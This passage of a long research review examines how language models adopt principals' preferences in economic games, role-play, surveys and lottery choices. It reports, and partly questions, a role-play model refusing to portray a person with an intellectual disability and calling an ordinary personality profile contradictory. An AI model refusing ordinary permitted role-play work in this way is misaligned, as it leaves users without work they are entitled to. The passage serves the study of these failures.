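In a second experiment, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which only shows that they preferred more money. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in its explanations GPT-4o always interpreted the choices as a sign that people preferred Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical. But they still introduced the examples by saying that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggested that there was a preference to find. A version without that sentence would have been a better test.

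The models also copied attitudes to risk. In a third experiment, they read about people who had accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Some descriptions showed people who were loss averse, meaning they gave losses more weight than equal gains, and others showed people who were keen to gamble. Qwen weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, and about 0.93 times as heavily after reading about keen gamblers. GPT-4o showed a smaller difference, with weights of about 1.24 and 1.07. The results were almost the same whether the description covered 43 people or 10,583.

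Finally, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models abstracts of scientific papers about loss aversion. GPT-4o's weight on losses was 1.79 after an abstract that reported a strong effect in people and 1.04 after one that reported almost none, compared with 1.09 without an abstract. This is weaker evidence of spontaneous copying, because the researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided. A follow-up suggests that changing the format can reduce the effect. When GPT-4o decided on all the bets at once, other people's behaviour influenced it only where the possible gain and loss were equal and copying therefore cost nothing on average.

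### A model that seemed to want penalties

In some games, players try to end up with as little of something as possible. A model that slipped back into treating more as better would make the worst available choice. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, had done this in a prisoner's dilemma with penalties as payoffs.

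In the ordinary version of Huynh and colleagues' game, two players who both choose option A get penalties of 6 each, and two who both choose B get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Huynh and colleagues also multiplied all the penalties by 0.1 or 10, which shouldn't affect the choices of a player who only wants the smallest penalty. When they multiplied by 0.1 and wrote the prompt in Vietnamese, Claude's penalties were high. They wrote that Claude "appears to misinterpret the unit magnitude" and had maximised penalties by mistake.

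The payoffs point to a simpler explanation. A player who wants a small penalty should choose A, which gives 6 instead of 10 if the other player chooses A, and 0 instead of 2 if the other player chooses B. A player who wants a large penalty should choose B, which gives the larger penalty in both cases. Claude leaned towards A when the figures were small. Two selfish players who correctly minimise their own penalties both choose A and get 6 each, so ordinary selfish play would produce high penalties.

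The article prints the scaled-down table with the two unequal outcomes swapped, so that the player who chooses A gets the penalty of 1 and the other gets nothing. If this is a misprint, the evidence doesn't support the claim that Claude maximised its penalties. If Claude saw the swapped table, choosing A would have been a mistake, and the claim would be more plausible. A one-player choice between a small penalty and a large one would test the claim without these difficulties.

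### Reasoning models and less familiar games

Some researchers doubt that memorization explains much of how models play. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments and argues that they were reasoning, because many situations were new, each model had its own style, and the models' explanations adapted to their opponents. The first argument is the strongest, since models could have different styles because they memorized different things, and a written explanation may not reflect what produced a choice.

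Researchers can also use games that have no famous answer. If two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4, there are 144 different games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) had several models play all of them. In the games that players can solve by ruling out inferior actions, the models chose the game-theoretic solution 71 to 89 per cent of the time. They did best where one action was better whatever the opponent did, and worse as the games required more reasoning. For most of the models, performance fell about as steeply as it does in people, but it fell much less for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. So when a model plays an unfamiliar game poorly, the cause may be the game's difficulty, even if the model seems to be relying on a familiar game.

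*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found a similar advantage for reasoning models in two ordinary games. They did better when analysis made the best move obvious, but they had trouble predicting and adapting to opponents. The best move is obvious in SILICA's ultimatum game, since a responder who wants points needs only to compare the offer with 40.

Other changed games are harder. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tripled what players win or lose when Paper meets Rock in rock-paper-scissors. Normally the safest strategy is to play each action a third of the time. After the change, an opponent could beat that strategy by always playing Paper, gaining 3 points a third of the time and losing 1 point a third of the time. The safe strategy is now to play Scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two 20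 per cent each:

- Rock earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0 against this mixture.
- Paper earns 0.2 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.
- Scissors earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.

The opponent can't gain by favouring any action. Although the change affects Rock and Paper, the right response is to play more Scissors, which few players would guess. Georgousis and colleagues also swapped which actions beat which, and changed the payoffs and action names of the prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that the models had trouble responding to changed incentives. The models included DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken them.

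*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) did test current frontier models, using matching pennies, a game in which Row wins if the two players' choices match and Column wins if they don't. It raised Row's prize for matching on Top and Left. In theory, Column should then choose Left less often: 20 per cent of the time if that prize is four times the prize for the other match, and 11 per cent if it is eight times. Row should still choose Top only half of the time, to stay unpredictable.

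When Qwen 3.8 and Nemotron played as Column and answered immediately, they hardly reacted to Row's bigger prize and chose Left slightly more than half of the time. Gemma 4 chose Left 32.5 per cent of the time with the fourfold prize and 28.5 per cent with the eightfold prize. People in Column's position often fail to react too, because they don't expect Row to pursue the bigger prize, so these models may have predicted Row's choice wrongly.

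When Gemma 4 played Row with reasoning, it reacted strongly to the bigger prize, choosing Top in all 40 replies under 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. An opponent who expected this could always choose Right and leave it with nothing. Rewording the prompt had little effect on how often three frontier models with reasoning chose each action. This stability doesn't show that they chose well, since Gemma 4's choices were also stable but were wrong against an opponent who could predict them.

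Nobody appears to have published results for current frontier models in SILICA's changed ultimatum game. A new test could tell each model to maximise its own points and state what the proposer gets after a rejection. A model offered 33 points would then have a clear choice between accepting them and rejecting the offer to get 40, and concern for the proposer could no longer justify accepting.

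## Preferences that conflict with a model's trained character

If post-training makes a model considerate, the model may have particular trouble with preferences for exploiting or harming people. Suppose a principal tells a model to be spiteful and gives it the choice described earlier. The spiteful option gives the model $5 and the other player $1, while the alternative gives each player $6.

A model could fail by refusing to play a spiteful person. It could also portray the person poorly, taking the equal split even though it can explain that a spiteful person wouldn't. Or it could misunderstand the preference, reading "spiteful" as "selfish" and taking the $6 because it is a dollar more. A simple score counts all three as errors. Refusals are usually obvious from the reply. An experimenter can tell poor portrayal from misunderstanding by separately asking the model what a spiteful person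 would choose.

Real failures can mix these types. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes refusals by HER-32B, a model trained for role-play. It sometimes declined to play someone with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. It also refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education, calling the profile contradictory. Xiao and colleagues reply that neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist. The model's objection to the personality was a mistaken belief about people that led to a refusal, though its objection to the missing education was more reasonable.

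### Heroes, egoists and villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether models play bad characters as well as good ones. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Two of the levels are egoists, who put their own interests first and may manipulate people, and villains, who actively try to harm others or cause chaos. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the story.

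AI raters then listed everything the model did out of character and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a long dialogue.

In one scene, a cunning queen called Maeve tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning enabled, wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits. The raters gave Maeve a lapse of severity 5 for revealing vital information and one of severity 3 for snarling with rage. If she spoke four times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1. GLM-4.6's Maeve had a single lapse of severity 4 and would score 3.2 on the same assumption.

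The table shows the average scores, the number of positive and negative traits in the 200 character descriptions at each level, and each level's share of the much larger collection the characters came from.

| Level | Average score | Positive traits | Negative traits | Share of source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 869 | 2 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 521 | 89 | 46.3% |
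| Egoists | 2.71 | 81 | 514 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 34 | 934 | 2.6% |

Most of the decline is between flawed but good characters and egoists, where the score falls by 0.43. It falls by only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, slightly more than the drop for one extra lapse of the lowest severity. The models therefore played bad characters only somewhat worse than good ones.

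Written reasoning made little difference to how well models played villains and egoists. Yi and colleagues compared seven models with reasoning on and off. The average score for villains was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without, and for egoists it was 2.69 with reasoning and 2.74 without. Three of the seven models played villains better with reasoning and four played them worse. These were leading models in 2025, but their developers have since released newer ones.

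### Is safety training responsible?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful behaviour. They point out that characters with negative traits received larger deductions, and that Claude models did worse on villains than their general chat rankings would suggest.

The details fit this explanation less well. The number of negative traits rises by 425 from flawed but good characters to egoists and by 420 from egoists to villains. If these traits caused the difficulty, the two drops in score should be similar, but the first is almost five times as large. Loyal paragons also received a larger average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), even though no safety training discourages loyalty.

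The evidence about Claude is mixed too. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 lower on villains than on paragons, but Grok 4 Fast fell by 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop of 0.64 equaled the average for the seven models. With reasoning on, Sonnet had the largest drop, at 0.81. Claude's Maeve failed because she was too openly hostile, which is surprising for a model trained to be nice. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage deception more than aggression. This is possible, but the model may simply have been bad at writing a schemer.

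A proper test of the explanation would compare the same models before and after safety training, but Yi and colleagues tested only finished chat models. They also didn't report how many replies were refusals, so their scores can't fully separate refusal from poor portrayal.

Scarcity in the training data, a rival explanation, could account for at most the small extra drop for villains. The biggest drop comes with egoists, who are more common in the source data than paragons. Villains make up only 2.6 per cent of that data, and models may have seen fewer examples of them in training, but 2.6 per cent of a very large body of fiction would still include many villains.

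The raters could also have created part of the gap. A good manipulator sounds sincere, and an AI rater with "manipulative" on its list of traits might mark a convincing kind remark as out of character. Yi and colleagues report no comparison with human raters. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt AI raters. Models saw two lines of dialogue and had to pick which of four characters had spoken the second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for people. Most of the dialogues came from CoSER, which Yi and colleagues also used.

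However, Zhou and colleagues kept only about a quarter of their original cases, discarding those that another model handled easily. Raters in Moral RolePlay also already know who is speaking. Other comparisons are more favourable to AI raters. In *SpeechRole* (2025), a test of spoken role-play, an AI rater agreed with people about which of two systems was better more than 75 per cent of the time on most measures. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) found that human ratings of speaking style correlated at only 0.25 with each other and above 0.30 with AI ratings, so human ratings are not a very reliable standard either.

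None of these comparisons shows whether AI raters are equally accurate for heroes and egoists. A simple check would be to have the raters score the novelists' original dialogue. If the original egoists also scored about 0.4 lower than the flawed heroes, the models' acting would not explain the gap.

### Survey answers before and after post-training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models' survey answers with those of real people. Moral RolePlay, which uses stories, lacks this comparison. They gave models the demographic profile of each respondent and had them answer 406 questions as that person. To measure bias, they numbered each question's N possible answers from least to most benevolent, divided each number by N, and subtracted the people's average from the model's. On a question with four answers, moving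 a tenth of the model's responses up by one step adds 0.025 to the measured bias.

The average bias was 0.027, so the models were only slightly too benevolent. The bias was larger for questions about avoiding harm (0.066) and for questions where one answer makes the respondent look good (0.059). The models included GPT-5.1, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are much newer than the models in most of the dictator-game experiments.

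Li and colleagues compared base models from Qwen2.5, an older family, with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Base models have had no post-training. Tuning increased the bias at four of five sizes, and most in the largest model. This is the best evidence here that post-training shifts models towards kinder answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions and follow a persona. A base model that often answers at random might look less benevolent than people only because most people give fairly benevolent answers.

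Li and colleagues then rewrote the personas to be antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm, and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. The models gave less benevolent answers in some categories, such as optimism about fairness. But on helping others, avoiding harm and looking good, their answers never fell below the average for ordinary people. On questions about looking good, the models may have been portraying the persona accurately, since a manipulative person might well lie on a survey. This explanation is less convincing for helping others and avoiding harm.

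The models seem to fail at least partly because they understand a persona somewhat better than they can play it. When Li and colleagues asked the same three models to predict which answer an ordinary persona would choose, the models showed less bias than when they answered as that persona. Some bias remained in the predictions, so the models may also have misunderstood the personas. Turning on reasoning reduced the bias in all three models tested, unlike in Moral RolePlay. Deliberation may help more with picking the right answer from a list than with writing a convincing scene.

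Li and colleagues could also correct the average answers by removing part of the model's default:

corrected P(answer) ∝ P(answer with persona) ÷ P(answer without persona)^α

The symbol ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses the kinder of two answers 80 per cent of the time without a persona and 60 per cent of the time with one. With α at 0.5, the corrected probability of the kinder answer is 43 per cent. This value of α brought Qwen3-32B's average close to the human average in all six categories. It hasn't been shown to work for malicious personas, whose answers should be far from average.

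### Selfish choices are easier than selfish characters

Models can often act selfishly when told to. All three models that Fan and colleagues tested followed self-interest perfectly in the dictator game, and two models in SILICA stopped cooperating altogether when given a self-interested persona. This seems to conflict with the finding that role-play gets much worse once the character is an egoist.

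Playing an egoist in a novel, however, takes more than choosing selfishly in a dictator game, where a model only compares two amounts of money. For the novel, it has to work out what the character wants, hide this from the other characters and sound like a particular person, so it can fail at the writing even if it would make every choice correctly. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also reports that when researchers changed the internal signals of Qwen2.5-7B to make it more or less altruistic, what it said did not always match its strategy. Scores for dialogue are therefore weak evidence about how a model will divide money.

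Models can also express unpleasant values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 models consistently gave low scores to care and fairness when they answered a moral values questionnaire as eight toxic personas. Li and colleagues' malicious personas started from ordinary demographic profiles, so the toxic personas may have been more extreme or vivid. The contrast suggests that the limit Li and colleagues found depends on the description and the questions, and is not a fixed inability.

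A persona can even influence a model too much. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) found that models given different persona descriptions reached different outcomes in games with the same payoffs, and that in some games personas kept the models from reaching the outcome with the highest payoff. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment by Proverbio and colleagues (2025) in which cooperative and selfish personalities changed how often four older models defected, but not always as game theory predicts. Some of these departures may be reasonable interpretations of a vague role.

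### Traits that rarely go together

A persona can be difficult even if each of its traits is ordinary. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) studied "incongruous" personas, in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Any one such combination may be unusual, but in the survey data behind the study, 44.5 per cent of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

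The researchers had seven models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 families write statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. GPT-4 agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,200 statements, though judging which opinion a statement supports is much simpler than rating a villain. The seven models are now very old.

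| Topic | Opinion only | Typical combination | Incongruous combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, models scored 9.7 percentage points lower on incongruous personas than on typical ones. In the "opinion only" column, where the persona had no political identity, GPT-3.5 expressed the political opinions correctly every time. When the opinion clashed with a political identity, it did so only 83.5 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 understood the opinions and was willing to express them, so the clash itself must have caused the errors. Liu, Diab and Fried suggest that the models overgeneralised from the group and fell back on the group's usual opinion.

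A clash with the model's own default mattered much less. Models expressed the opinion they had chosen in a multiple-choice survey more reliably than the alternative in only 51.5 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. More intensive post-training was also associated with better results. Llama-based models trained only on example answers scored 81.1 per cent, while those trained with human feedback scored 90.3 per cent. The two groups learned from different data, so the training method may not fully explain the difference. The models trained with human feedback also wrote less varied statements, and improved most on opinions associated with liberals and women.

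### Many personas, similar answers

A model can play each persona recognisably but still make the personas too similar as a group. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, occupation, politics and personality, and had the models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. They compared these answers with those of 2,058 Americans, treating each set of 44 answers as a point in space.

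Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close other humans are. Xiao and colleagues measure clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 when the simulated people are spread out irregularly and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps. Complexity is an estimate of the number of independent ways similar individuals can differ.

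| Respondents | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer 83.7 per cent of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied widely but rarely resembled those of any real person. No model matched people on all three measures, and adding more personas didn't change that.

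The personas may account for some of the clustering. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits, which allows only 243 combinations, so even a model that played every persona perfectly might produce clusters. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it received the profiles of the 2,058 real people.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait was 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, where 2 would be huge. A fairer comparison is with people selected for high or low levels of a trait, since the personas differ on it by design. If the trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people would be about 4 standard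 deviations apart. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap of 4.2 is unremarkable, but Qwen3-32B's is still extreme.

Describing a persona in more detail doesn't necessarily help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart different personas were in a model's internal signals. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance was 14.38 when personas had only an age and a gender, and 5.90 when they had the most attributes. Personas that are closer together internally may still choose differently. In marketing tasks, personas with only an age and gender predicted people's behaviour with 61.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.7 per cent for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7 per cent for those written by experts. The detailed profiles may have described the wrong customers, or the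 models may have used the extra details badly.

These measures of collapse don't separate rare combinations of traits from common ones. The 9.7-point gap that Liu, Diab and Fried found is more direct evidence that rarity makes a persona harder to play, but it comes from models released in 2023.

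## Conveying a preference by description, by example and by training

In most experiments so far, researchers described a preference in words. A principal can also show a model examples of choices that follow from the preference, train the model to have it, or change the model's internal signals while it runs. Studies of these methods mostly use attitudes to risk, which are easy to express as numbers, but few of them are rare among people.

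A model can respond strongly to any of the four methods without acting on the preference. To check, an experimenter has to work out which choice the preference implies in a particular situation, preferably one unlike those used to convey it, and see whether the model makes that choice.

### Risk personas in an auction

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave descriptions of personas with different attitudes to risk to four models that developers have since replaced: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The risk-averse persona would pay $4 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing, the risk-neutral one $5, and the risk-seeking one $6. These attitudes are mild. If a persona values money as a power of the amount, $4 implies a power of about 0.76 and $6 about 1.36.

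The models then bid against two others in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder had a private value for the prize between $0 and $49. The best bid is that value, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. Suppose the prize is worth $30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $25, bidding $30 earns $5, while bidding $24 earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is $35, bidding $36 wins the prize at a loss of $5. A bid of $30 can never lose money, so neither a cautious bidder nor a risk-seeking one gains by bidding a different amount.

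The right bid was therefore the same under all three personas, but the models' bids were not.

| Persona | Average distance between bid and value |
|---|---|
| None | $3.20 |
| Risk-averse | $4.71 |
| Risk-neutral | $2.57 |
| Risk-seeking | $3.49 |

All four models moved further from the right bid under the risk-averse persona, mostly by bidding too little. Under the risk-seeking persona, Claude overbid by $8.40 on average while the other three changed much less, a large difference that the average across models hides.

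The description clearly affected the models' plans. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the share of plans that mentioned risk rose from 29 to 99 per cent under the risk-averse persona. When a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid close to it. But the models linked caution with low bids, which is wrong in this auction. It would also be wrong in an ordinary first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, because a low bid risks losing a profitable prize. In the standard theory, risk aversion therefore leads people to bid more in a first-price auction.

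The mistake cost little money. If both rivals bid their true values, a bidder with a value of $30 who bids $4.71 too little gives up about 25 cents of an expected profit of about $3.75. But the risk-averse persona also led to mistakes in a second task, where four students each ranked four schools. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicant and rejects the others, who move on to their next choices. A rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere, so students should rank the schools honestly whatever their attitude to risk. The persona raised the share of pairs of schools in the wrong order from 4.2 to about 18.8 per cent. The models may have moved a safer school up the list, which is a sensible precaution under some other admission systems.

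Explaining the auction helped the models more than any of the personas did. One prompt described the two possible outcomes (win and pay the second-highest bid, or lose and pay nothing) and included the fact that a bid determines only whether the bidder wins. This prompt reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. It assigned no preference, so much of the original error probably came from misunderstanding the auction.

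The persona results cover only the four older models. Without a persona, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 3 cents. Wording could still mislead some of these newer models. When Zhu and colleagues restated the payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and correctly worked out the best strategy for that format.

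None of the three attitudes is uncommon among people, and the experiment can't show whether the models could have followed them. Testing that would require a task in which the attitude changes the right answer. For example, a chooser whose utility is the dollar amount raised to the power 0.76 values an even chance of $100 at about $40, so they should accept a sure $45 in place of the gamble but refuse a sure $35.

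### From "barely" to "slightly"

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* used such a task. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a gamble with equal chances of winning more or fewer tokens. The researchers varied the prize and recorded when the model switched to the gamble. If the value the model places on tokens is a power of their number, the switching point determines the exponent.

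| Prize at which the model switches | Implied power |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.5 |
| 125 tokens | 0.76 |
| 100 tokens | 1 |
| 75 tokens | 1.7 |
| 50 tokens or fewer | None |

Without a persona, the model switched at about 125 tokens. This reflects almost exactly the same risk attitude as the risk-averse persona in the auction study, so giving this model that persona would have meant telling it to do what it already did.

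The researchers then tried personas with different degrees of risk-taking. A "barely risky" persona had no effect. A "slightly risky" one made the model switch at 20 to 25 tokens, so it gave up a certain 50 tokens for a coin toss that could yield at most 25. The researchers describe this as extreme risk-seeking, but no attitude to risk can justify the choice if the model prefers more tokens to fewer, because even winning the toss yields less than the certain 50.

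The prompt called the options "Safe Option" and "Risky Option", and the persona said that the model slightly likes to take risks, so the model may have matched "risks" to "Risky" without weighing the amounts. An experimenter could test this by calling the options A and B.

In both studies, describing a character trait pushed the model towards behaviour that people associate with the trait. Descriptions of a rule have worked better. Horton and colleagues told models to care only about their own payoff and got almost perfect results, and Abels and colleagues got a broad match after putting 24 formulas into ordinary words. "You slightly like to take risks" doesn't specify how much risk to take. A principal could instead write that the model should value x tokens at x to the power of 1.2, or, for a less mathematical reader, that it should take the gamble whenever the prize is at least 90 tokens.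 The formula applies to any gamble but requires the model to do the calculation, while the 90-token threshold covers only this one gamble.

### Examples of someone else's choices

A principal who can't state a rule may still be able to recognise a good choice. In the same study, the researchers put six worked examples in Llama's prompt, each with reasoning, and varied how many ended with the gamble being chosen, from none to all six.

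The examples had no visible effect on risk-taking. The model switched at 97 to 101 tokens whatever they showed, which the researchers call indistinguishable from the baseline. Their baseline was about 125 tokens when they ran the model through a different service, so the technical set-up seems to have mattered more than the examples. In the ultimatum game, however, the smallest offer the model accepted fell from about 40 tokens to about 10 as more of the examples showed a player accepting an offer.

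The choice of examples may explain part of the difference, because an example is informative only if people with different preferences would choose differently. Someone who takes a 50% chance of 180 tokens over a sure 50, for instance, could have almost any attitude to risk.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran the most careful comparison of examples and descriptions, using real people's preferences. In the first part of the experiment, American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. In the second part, they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers didn't tell them that the agents would be judged against these choices, since people might then have tried to match their own instructions.

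Participants had a financial reason to take the task seriously, because each person's bonus came from one randomly selected lottery that either they or one of the agents had chosen. Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers removed six whose instructions were useless (including two that were empty and one that said "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the box, leaving 267.

Both agents were versions of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, with reasoning switched on. One received the person's 13 earlier choices, and the other received the written instructions.

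| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a lottery out of 13. The agents achieved much of their score even without information about the person. Instructions raised that baseline score by 6 points, and choices by 9.

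Claude's score of 74 per cent may also be closer to the maximum than it looks, because people don't always make the same choice twice. As a benchmark, the researchers fitted a standard expected utility model to each person's 13 example choices. The model predicted 75 per cent of the later choices, which is not significantly different from Claude's score. The two made the same prediction 80 per cent of the time.

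Two examples worked as well as the written instructions when they came from the harder pairs or from the pairs designed to reveal departures from expected utility, but not when they came from the easy pairs. In the easy pairs, one lottery was better in every respect or had a much higher average payoff, so most people made the same choice.

The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Two had stakes ten times as high, and most of the others differed only slightly. An agent could have done fairly well by finding the most similar earlier pair and copying the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a preference carried over to new questions of the same kind, but not that it would carry over to decisions about insurance or a pension.

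Earlier evidence suggests that a model can learn from examples of this kind. According to Ellis and Huang, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT model simulated choice data and found that it could adapt its recommendations to a person's risk aversion. With simulated choices, the experimenter knows the exact preference behind the examples and can check every recommendation against it. Real people's choices include mistakes and changes of mind, so they don't reveal preferences as exactly.

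### Whose fault a bad instruction is

When a model fails to follow a description, the model may have misread it or the principal may have written it badly. To separate these explanations, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's choices, along with the same information and guidance the person had received, and had it write instructions. A second copy of Claude that saw only these instructions got 73 per cent right. This was significantly better than the score with human instructions and about as good as the score with the choices themselves.

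So a text can convey nearly everything Claude could learn from the 13 choices, and Claude can act on such a text. Most of the gap must then come from what people wrote. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, which used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people.

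A repeat with GPT-5.4 supports this interpretation. GPT-5.4 scored 71 per cent with instructions it wrote itself, no better than with the human ones, but 74 per cent with Claude's. Since the same model was reading the instructions each time, the higher score came from the quality of the writing.

The researchers also offer weaker evidence. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when a person's instructions were closer in meaning to Claude's. But this similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap, and the relationship narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

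A person's later choices may also differ from their written instruction for reasons other than bad writing. The experiment treats those choices as the person's true preference. Someone who writes "always take the higher average payoff" and then avoids a risky lottery may have described their preference badly, or may have accurately described how they want decisions made and then failed to follow it. In the second case, an agent that followed the instruction would score worse, although it might serve the person better.

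The two kinds of information often led to different choices. With Claude, the agent that saw the instructions and the agent that saw the choices disagreed on a quarter of the lotteries. When the researchers gave one agent both kinds of information, Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain this difference, because Anthropic's gives priority to a user's stated goals. This is only a plausible guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

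People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of participants, the agent with the instructions did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. When the researchers asked everyone to pick one of the two agents, 56 per cent picked the better one, leaving out the ties, which is not significantly better than chance.

### People who depart from expected utility

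Six of the 13 pairs tested for patterns like those in Maurice Allais's lotteries. With prizes of $30 and $40, for example, one set of questions would include these two:

- $30 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of $40
- A 25 per cent chance of $30, or a 20 per cent chance of $40

The second question is the same as the first, except that both chances are divided by four. Under expected utility, this cannot change which option is better, so a person should choose the $30 option both times or the $40 option both times. But many people take the certain $30 in the first question and the chance of $40 in the second.

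As with Allais's lotteries, disappointment aversion can explain the switch. With d at 1 and every dollar worth the same, a disappointment-averse person values the 80 per cent chance of $40 at $26.67, so they take the certain $30. In the second question, they value the chance of $30 at $4.29 and the chance of $40 at $4.44, so they take the chance of $40. Their choice changes because they risk disappointment only by gambling in the first question, but will probably be disappointed whichever option they take in the second.

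Ellis and Huang counted how many times out of four opportunities each person's choices reversed like this, in either direction. Their estimates imply the following scores.

| Number of reversals | Agent with instructions | Agent with choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 78% | 1 point |
| 2 | 69% | 73% | 4 points |
| 4 | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

For people who always followed expected utility, it made little difference whether the agent saw their instructions or their choices. The gap grew with each reversal because the instructions became less useful faster than the choices did.

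Careless answers could produce some of these reversals. Someone who chose at random would show two reversals out of four on average, and no agent could predict their later choices. But random answers alone would pull both agents' accuracy towards 50 per cent and narrow the gap between them. The gap widened, so these people's choices probably contained a real pattern that their instructions left out.

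The researchers attribute this to such preferences having more parts. To describe an expected utility preference, a person only has to say how much they value different amounts of money. People with other preferences must also explain how they treat probabilities, or how much they fear disappointment, which their choices reflect but they may never have put into words.

This is the study's best evidence on uncommon preferences, but the preferences are uncommon only in that they fall outside the standard economic model. The pattern is common among the participants, three quarters of whom had at least one reversal. The results may differ for rare preferences. For example, someone who wants to end up with as little money as possible can say so in one sentence, but a model that saw only their choices might take those choices for mistakes.

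### Training a model on a formula

Unlike descriptions and examples, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the principal doesn't have to repeat the preference in every prompt. Developers usually train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Buchanan and Foster instead trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose between portfolios according to a utility function.

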